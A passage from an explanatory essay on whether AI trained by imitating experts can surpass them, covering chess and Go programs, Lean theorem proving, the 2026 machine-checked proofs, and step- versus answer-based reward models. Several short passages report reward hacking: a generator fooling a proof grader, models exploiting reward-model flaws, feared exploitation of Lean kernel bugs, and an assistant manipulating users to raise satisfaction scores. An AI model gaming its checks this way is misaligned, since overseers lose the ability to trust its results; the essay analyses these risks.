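A network trained on many players can take a similar vote. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in some position and the others make various mistakes. A network that imitates the players perfectly gives the right move a probability of 60%. It errs as often as they do if it picks moves at random according to the learned probabilities, but it is always right in this position if it picks the most probable move. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1 the network uses the learned probabilities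 unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can take a copy past its sources. They assumed that *k* experts all face the same kinds of positions and contribute equally to the data. At a temperature of 1, a perfect copy's average reward is

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

where *R*ᵢ is the average reward of expert *i*. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the copy can't beat the best expert. In this setting the ceiling argument is a theorem. But if always choosing the most probable move earns more than the best expert does, then so does any low enough temperature.

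To test this, the team trained networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received the moves as text and had no access to the board or the rules. They played 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature near 0, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

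The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Their data partly support this, since players' choices varied less when the rating cap was higher, but they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

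The size of the gain is uncertain because the networks were rated against computer opponents, while the caps are based on ratings from a site where people mostly play each other. These two kinds of rating can differ greatly. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs. The effect of temperature is more certain because the team measured it on a single scale.

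### Why shared errors defeat the vote

The calculation with three advisers assumes that they make mistakes independently. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting can even lower accuracy. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a copy that chooses moves according to the learned probabilities avoids it 40% of the time, while a copy that always picks the most probable move always falls for it.

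Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the effect outside chess. They invented facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who were right about some and wrong about others, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and the errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the correct answer was usually the most common one.

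People who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions. A model can still surpass each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know, so that lawyers supply most of the text on law and cryptographers most of the text on codes. It may also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could. These two mechanisms are unlikely to help much with a chess position that nearly all players misjudge.

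Training on many radiologists' readings would likewise do little for the cancers that most of them miss in dense breasts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues similarly say that their result shows the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise.

### Learning from a chess program's verdicts

If imitating humans limits a system's ability, developers can train it to imitate a stronger player. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network plays by rating each legal move and choosing the one with the highest rating, without looking further ahead. Nearly every new game contains positions that were not in the training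 data, so the network could not succeed by memorizing that data.

This training is closer to process supervision than to imitation, because the network learns from judgments of every available move. In a test with smaller networks, those trained on Stockfish's judgments solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, while those trained only on its chosen move solved 65.7%. The difference seems to come largely from the amount of data, since each position has one chosen move but about 30 legal moves to judge.

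The large network's rating of 2895 against people is grandmaster level for fast games. The following ratings come from a tournament between programs, so they can't be compared with the 2895. AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move when they searched.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's verdicts | 2299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish, with the time limit used for the verdicts | Not tested | 2711 |
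| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

The network was rated about 400 points below its teacher, Stockfish, and also had some help from it. Stockfish's evaluations gave all forced wins the same value of 100%, so training gave the network no preference for quick wins, and it sometimes failed to finish a won game. When its five best moves were all rated almost certain to win, the team used Stockfish to choose among them.

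Stockfish's level still matters, but the players in the original games no longer set the limit. Ruoss and colleagues expect that a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish itself. Training on a stronger program can produce a stronger network. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on games that Leela had played using search. Choosing moves directly, it reached 2374, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale.

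### Adding search to a copy

Allie shows how a copy can fall short of its sources and how search can help. It learned from 91 million human games across a wide range of ratings. Its developers then had several versions of it and Maia play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against players rated around 2500, the versions of Allie performed as follows:

| Version of Allie | Performance rating |
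|---|---|
| Follows the learned probabilities | 2136 |
| Always plays the most probable move | 2260 |
| Searches equally before every move | 2318 |
| Searches longer where people would think longer | 2528 |

The first version of the model was set to play at its opponents' level but played well below it, so training did not produce the copy that the ceiling argument starts from. The model lost pieces in ways that strong players do not, probably because strong players look ahead and the record of a game contains only the moves they chose. Always picking the most probable move closed about a third of the gap in playing strength.

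The last two versions both averaged 50 simulations per move, but the better one ran more in positions where the model predicted a person would take longer. Search also helped the language model that learned to write out chess search trees.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe Allie as learning exclusively from humans. Its data did all come from humans, but Allie also learned to predict who won each game, and its search uses those predictions to tell good positions from bad ones. The improvement therefore came from combining a copied policy with game outcomes and exact knowledge of the rules. It brought Allie up to the level of strong players in its training data, but not clearly beyond it. AlphaGo is evidence that a system can begin by copying people and go far beyond them.

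### Which ceiling claims survive

The claim that a system trained by imitation can never outplay the people it learned from is false. Maia and the *Transcendence* networks both did so without search or a reward for winning. Some narrower claims hold up better:

- A copy that chooses moves with the probabilities it learned can't beat the best of its sources on average, if they contribute equally and face the same positions.
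- Choosing the most probable move removes errors that vary from player to player, but it keeps the ones that most players share.
- A system trained on another program's verdicts tends to stay below that program.

The second limit matters most for experts. Weak players make many unrelated mistakes, so averaging their moves helps a lot. The best players make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them may come from what nobody in the field yet understands. The *Transcendence* networks no longer improved on their sources at a rating cap of 1500, which is about average on Lichess, although the experiment did not test higher caps.

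Starting with imitation does not by itself impose these limits on a system. They depend on whether something other than the experts' choices later corrects it. AlphaGo Master, for example, began from human games and surpassed every human player once training rewarded it for winning.

### Why games favor outcome training

Go is nearly ideal for training on outcomes. The exact rules were among the few things Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero. With them, the program could work out precisely which position follows each move during its search, and score a finished game without human judgment. Silver and colleagues say the method applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Playing against itself also gives a program an opponent of its own strength, so even a weak program wins often enough to learn from the results.

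Winning is the whole purpose of a game of Go, so a program that gets better at winning is pursuing the real goal rather than a substitute for it. In medicine, even a correct diagnosis is only a means to the patient's health, and no simulator can predict exactly how a patient would have fared with a different one.

Trials in Go are also quick and harmless. AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 29 million games, each with a certain result. Mirai, the breast cancer model, had only a few thousand positive examples, and each came from a real patient and took up to several years to produce. Developers cannot let an image reader call thousands of tumors harmless to find out what happens. In Christiano's terms, self-play is a low-stakes setting, because no single game matters and training can use its result almost immediately.

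These conditions explain why self-play could completely replace expert data in Go, and why it might not do so in a hospital. Even in Go, people have found serious flaws in programs with superhuman ratings, so such a rating does not guarantee sound play in every position.

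## Theorem proving with a machine-checked result

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Rewarding a system for accepted proofs is therefore outcome training that also verifies each step, which elsewhere requires process supervision. In Go, for example, the rules determine only who won, so a player can make a bad move and still win. But rewarding accepted proofs doesn't teach the system to work like a mathematician, since any valid proof earns the same reward.

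### What the checker does with a proof

This short proof in Lean establishes that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement. They introduce four whole numbers and two assumptions, called `ha` and `hb`, and then the claim. The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of an equation with the other, and Lean keeps track of what remains to be shown:

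| Step | Remaining goal |
|---|---|
| Start | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| Replace a, using `ha` | 2m + b = 2(m + n) |
| Replace b, using `hb` | 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) |
| Multiply out, using the library theorem `Nat.mul_add` | 2m + 2n = 2m + 2n |

The two sides now match, so the proof is complete. If the statement had been a + b = 2(m × n), the third rewrite would have had no sum to multiply out, and Lean would have reported an error.

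Commands like `rw`, called *tactics*, are complicated programs that may contain bugs. Lean therefore requires each tactic to produce a full record of its inferences, which a small program called the *kernel* checks against the rules of logic.

Lean also accepts a one-word proof of the same theorem, `omega`, which runs an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. A system trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs would receive the same reward for `omega` as for the three rewrites, although a student would learn nothing from `omega`.

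Proofs can also cite previously proved theorems. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 of them, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs, first by imitation and then from the results of its own attempts.

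A language model trained on code and mathematical text was fine-tuned on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired a goal with the tactic the human author used next. This is behavior cloning from clean solutions, since Mathlib leaves out failed attempts.

The team then trained AlphaProof using reinforcement learning with a tree search like AlphaZero's, in which the remaining goals are the positions and the tactics are the moves. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but a prover needs problems, and few exist in formal language. The team had another model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them variants of the same problem. Translation errors did limited harm because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, and Lean can still check the result.

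For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it had seen the question. It generated many variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and practiced on those. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as the same learning loop, run on one theorem and its variants instead of the general problem collection.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. It was the first time AI had reached medal level. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

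The human proofs mainly gave AlphaProof a starting point. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, but a prover that picks tactics at random will almost never finish a difficult proof, so it has no successes to learn from. Imitation made AlphaProof good enough to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning could then build on those successes. Human mathematicians also supplied the definitions and theorems it cited. But the reward did not depend on whether its proofs resembled theirs, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* attributes AlphaProof's advantage over earlier provers, which were trained on fixed collections, to learning from its own attempts.

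DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also from 2025, made more use of plans. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes it as combining reasoning in ordinary language with reasoning in Lean. A large general model sketched a proof and wrote an outline in Lean, with placeholders for the unproved intermediate claims. A smaller prover filled in the placeholders one at a time. When it had filled them all, the developers joined the pieces into a complete proof and trained the final model on the sketch and proof together.

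They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that Lean accepted. Early in this training, they also rewarded keeping the planned intermediate claims in the final proof. Lean doesn't require this, so the second reward was for following a procedure, though one that came from another model rather than an expert. The final model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, though newer systems have far surpassed it.

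### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Developers who wanted to reward such writing automatically therefore trained models on problems with a short final answer. By early 2025, models trained this way did very well on the AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems and requires full proofs. Expert graders scored each proof out of seven points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25% of the points, and every other model in the original comparison earned less than 5%. The proofs often assumed what they needed to prove, or treated a pattern found in small cases as established. Some models put a final answer in a box when the problem hadn't asked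 for one, a habit that training on final answers would reward.

The gap is what one would expect if training rewarded only final answers. A correct answer guessed from a few small cases earns full marks on the AIME but almost none at an Olympiad. The test had only six problems, but the scores were too low for that to matter much.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a response to this problem, which was to train a grader for whole proofs. It has three main parts:

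- The grader reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It earns reward for matching the scores that human experts gave.
- A second model checks whether the flaws on the grader's list are real. Without it, the grader could earn full reward by inventing a flaw in a proof that deserved a low score for some other reason.
- A generator writes proofs and assesses them. It earns reward for a good proof and for an accurate assessment, so admitting a flaw pays better than hiding it.

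As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so the developers ran the grader many times on each difficult proof and used the combined verdict as a new training label. This reduced the need for human experts. With a lot of computing time per problem, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates.

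This is process supervision in the sense that the grader looks for bad steps, though it gives the whole proof a single score. The method works where Lean can't, but it is less reliable because the generator may learn to write flawed proofs that the grader accepts, as with any reward model.

Models have since moved from competition problems to research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Models also help find errors in people's proofs. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), when a 940-page human-written draft on the hypothesis appeared in November 2026, readers using several AI models reported problems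 within about eight hours.

### The theorems of 2026

Some of the machine-checked results of 2026 were new proofs, and others were translations of existing human proofs. Only the new proofs give much evidence about whether human experts' work limits what a system can prove.

Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more, belongs to the second group. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof, 13 million lines long, that its AI system Claude had written in 11 days. For comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took around 20 work-years of human labor.

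The agents had a human proof to follow and kept its overall strategy, but many of their intermediate results were different. Asher (2026) found this in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* by using AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. Some of the results in the code covered only the special curves that the proof needs, while the papers had proved more general ones.

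The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them, and the original proof that the list is complete takes up roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines.

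The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but 34 were more significant. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to take another route. A system trained to reproduce the published proof would have been fully rewarded for reproducing its error, whereas Lean would accept only a valid proof.

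Two famous problems had no human proof to translate. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, both with Lean versions. The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The permanent is like the determinant but without the minus signs.

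The other was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the conjecture is that all the function's important zeros lie on a single line. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and also covered a generalization of the hypothesis.

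Nobody could have trained a system to copy an expert's proof of either theorem, so a system can go beyond the proofs experts have already written. But the results can't be credited to outcome training alone. Claude learned from human writing before it attempted the proofs, and Torres cites a report that Alpöge guided it through months of repeated work. In a first analysis, the argument appeared to use the full power of modern number theory, which people built. This case is closer to AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, than to AlphaGo Zero.

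### What mathematicians make of proofs they can't read

The Riemann proof came with no paper that a person could read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well "digested" they were. One had a readable proof, another had a paper with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing up, and the Riemann hypothesis came last. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

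People immediately began trying to extract the ideas from the proof. Within two days, Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, an unfinished 265-page guide written with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, which it states in classical terms but does not prove. On November 25, a team at Anthropic and Claude released a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Lean accepts valid proofs regardless of length, and the compact edition is less than half a percent as long as the original, so most of the original's length was not due to the difficulty of the theorem.

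Mathematicians disagree about how much an unread proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from, and that the AI proofs don't qualify. The pseudonymous number theorist Persiflage (2026) also tells students in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that understanding is the goal, but welcomes the result as something to understand. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for explanations of why an argument takes the form it does, as well as for new proofs.

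De Toffoli and Duede's standard is demanding even for human proofs. They acknowledge that these often have gaps and small mistakes, and few people can have read all 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups. The disagreement is partly about what a proof is for. A reader can rely on the checker to know whether a theorem is true, but needs an argument they can follow to adapt the proof's method to another problem.

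### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement looks right but is false, because in Lean ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a translator accidentally includes assumptions that can't all hold, such as *n* ≥ 3 and *n* < 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that covers no cases.

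Short statements are easy for an expert to check, but some depend on long chains of definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. If one were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group, and the theorem would be false.

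A formal proof may also prove less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Buzzard discusses, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it proved the conjecture.

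The best-documented mistranslation concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, when an outside force acts on the fluid, solutions can blow up, meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. A Lean version accompanied the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two proofs do not correspond.

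People tend to confuse two tasks: finding any proof of a given formal statement that Lean will accept, and faithfully translating a written argument, including its definitions and intermediate steps. An AI system can succeed at the first by changing the argument, in which case Lean's acceptance of the proof is no evidence that the written version is sound. The theorem is still true if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but a mathematician who builds on a step in the written proof is relying on something Lean never checked.

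The Riemann hypothesis was easier to verify in this respect, because there was no written argument to compare and experts had already put the statement in Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement in Mathlib is the Riemann hypothesis, as experts in both Lean and number theory had confirmed.
2. The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people reproduced.
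3. The theorem that the code proves is identical to the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison programs.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The last check guards against bugs in the kernel. AI models had found several in 2026, and some people worried that a system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try this without being asked to, but wrote a new checker anyway. It comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. The new checker accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

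## Rewarding steps or answers in language models

Lean can't check reasoning that a language model writes in ordinary language. Developers can instead have a program check the final answer, which costs almost nothing, or have the steps judged, which at first meant paying people. Most comparisons of the two methods use mathematics problems with short answers, so that a program can mark the answers and people can mark the reasoning.

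### Two kinds of reward model

An *answer-scoring reward model*, usually called an outcome reward model, estimates the chance that a solution's final answer is right. A *step-scoring reward model*, usually called a process reward model, estimates the chance that the steps so far are right. Both are language models that read a solution and output probabilities. They can share the same design and training method, and differ mainly in the labels they learn from.

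*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the answer label and the step labels conflict. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A model wrote that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day contains two days, so the answer is 6 × 2 = 12. Because the answer is right, an answer-scoring model would learn to rate this solution highly, while a step-scoring model would learn to accept the first step and reject the second.

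Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated chance that step *i* is right, and the product estimates the chance that every step is right. Steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.38, so one doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since 100 steps rated 0.99 each give only 0.37. Some developers use the lowest step score instead.

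### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often each system gave a wrong answer and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people checked 200 correctly answered problems per system.

Some of their systems started from a language model prompted with five worked examples, and others from a model trained to imitate thousands of human solutions. To train on answers, they generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained the model on those that reached the right answer. To train on steps, they generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the step-scoring model rated highest. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

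| Starting point | Further training | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | On answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | On answers | Answer-scoring model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | On answers | Answer-scoring model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | On steps | Step-scoring model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

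The third row shows the best system that learned directly from answers, without imitating human solutions. Out of 1,000 problems, it would answer 834 correctly, but about 103 of those solutions would contain a wrong step. The system trained on steps would answer 871 correctly, and about 33 of those solutions would be flawed. The two systems are fairly close in accuracy, but a student learning from the first would see about three times as many bad explanations, and checking the answers wouldn't reveal them because the answers are correct.

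These counts are rough because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters found it, the answer-trained system has about 18 flawed solutions and the step-trained one about 4. If one rater is enough, the numbers are about 190 and 62.

The two systems also differ in more than their feedback. The system in the fourth row imitated human solutions and then trained on answers, and its reasoning was about as sound as the step-trained system's. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore seems to come from imitating human solutions rather than from step labels. The experiment wasn't a strong test of step labels, because it had only 1,560 labeled solutions, so few that the step-scoring model began as a copy of the answer-scoring one.

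Surprisingly, the answer-scoring model was fairly good at judging steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. When they used its scores to train the system that started from five examples, the share of right answers reached with wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

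They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other fields, bad steps can help a system get a good result. For example, an assistant scored on user satisfaction could raise its score by manipulating users.

A reward model's scores can also be used to decide when a system should not answer. The system that imitated human solutions and used the step-scoring model to choose among its own got 14.1% of answers wrong. When it declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, it got 2.7% of the rest wrong, about a fifth of the original rate. The same policy cut the error rate of the system trained only on answers to about a third of its original level. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate confidence more accurately when the steps it scores are sound, though they did not test this explanation.

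### 800,000 judged steps

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels and used harder problems, taken from a collection of competition questions called MATH. People marked the steps of GPT-4's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The team mostly showed the labelers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current step-scoring model. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the model had not detected, so labeling it was more informative than labeling an obvious failure. In a later test, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

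To test the reward models, the team had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems and let each reward model pick one. The step-scoring model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, a very high score at the time. The answer-scoring model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-scoring model got 72.9% right, the answer-scoring model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

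Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-scoring model in place of human labelers and labeled the same solutions in three ways:

- whether each step was right, up to the first mistake;
- whether the whole solution was right, according to the large model;
- whether the final answer was right.

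The reward models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data, and those trained on final answers performed worst. The gap between the two weakest kinds comes from solutions like the one about Tyrion's masks, which a check of the final answer wrongly marks as good.

Step labels give the same information as answer labels when a solution is right, but more when it is wrong. An answer label shows only that a wrong solution has a mistake somewhere, while step labels show where the first mistake is. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so learning that another one failed is not very informative.

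Lightman and colleagues used their two reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train GPT-4 with reinforcement learning. A reward model's flaws do less damage in this setting because the system writing the solutions isn't learning to exploit them. They also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so unlike Uesato and colleagues, they did not measure how many correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

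### Why the two studies disagree

Uesato and colleagues found that step feedback made little difference to the number of right answers, while Lightman and colleagues found a large advantage. Lightman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the number of step labels. In their controlled comparison, step labels were better when the number of solutions was equal, but a small number of solutions with step labels gave about the same accuracy as a large number with answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. GPT-4's greater ability doesn't seem to be the reason, since the advantage also appeared in models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power.

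The length of the problems probably matters too. Grade-school problems take only a few steps, so knowing which step contains the mistake adds less than it would in a longer problem.

The usual objection to step labels is that they cost more than answer labels, but the difference depends on the field. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem for almost nothing. Where no program can check the answer, a person has to read the solution until they find a mistake or reach the end, and marking the first mistake adds little work. This would often be true of a written X-ray reading, unless the developers already have a biopsy result to check it against.

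### Step labels estimated from answers

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labelers with a language model that finishes incomplete solutions. To label a step, they had the model continue from it eight times and checked the final answers. The *hard estimate* labels the step as good (1) if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The *soft estimate* is the share of continuations that do. If two of the eight succeed, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.25.

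The reward model trained on hard estimates chose among 256 solutions to each problem, written by a version of LLaMA2-70B, an open model. It picked a correct answer for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an answer-scoring model. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores were 93.2% and 91.8%. Reinforcement learning with the estimated step labels raised a smaller model's MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%, while answer scores raised it to 31.3%.

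But these labels estimate whether a particular model will succeed after taking a step, rather than whether the step is correct. A false step gets a good label if the model later corrects it or reaches the right answer by luck, and a valid step gets a bad label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

The difference matters when the aim is to find errors. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list scores for two reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's estimated labels scored 28.9. Forecasts of success can therefore help a system get more answers right but be of little use to a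 reviewer who wants to know where a solution went wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how far a language model could get with rewards for answers alone. The first of its two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model, trained only to predict text, and went straight to reinforcement learning without imitating worked examples of reasoning. It wrote 16 answers to each question. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, or whether a program passed its tests, and on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, but not on the content of that reasoning.

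The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly stopped to check its work and try other approaches, though this training included no examples of how to do so.

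DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using learned reward models here, whether for answers or for steps. The model being trained learns to exploit their flaws during long reinforcement learning runs, and retraining a reward model to fix those flaws takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The company saw this exploitation again when it later used reward models for general helpfulness, and it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit than a neural network that scores whether a step looks right.

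DeepSeek also argues that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better ways to reason. Researchers tested the same argument with chess and Go programs, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero is weaker evidence for it than AlphaGo Zero. R1-Zero's base model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it did not have to discover mathematical reasoning from scratch.

The reasoning became hard to read. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, since a reader's convenience earned it nothing. To make the second model, DeepSeek-R1, more readable, the company brought imitation back:

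1. It trained the base model on a few thousand curated examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style.
2. It used reinforcement learning again, adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers, selected the best and trained on them along with examples of other tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has since added DeepSeek-R1, puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
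4. It finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The language reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. Keeping the chain of thought in a single language made it easier to read, but neither the curated examples nor the language reward checked whether its steps were true.

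### New ability or better use of old ability
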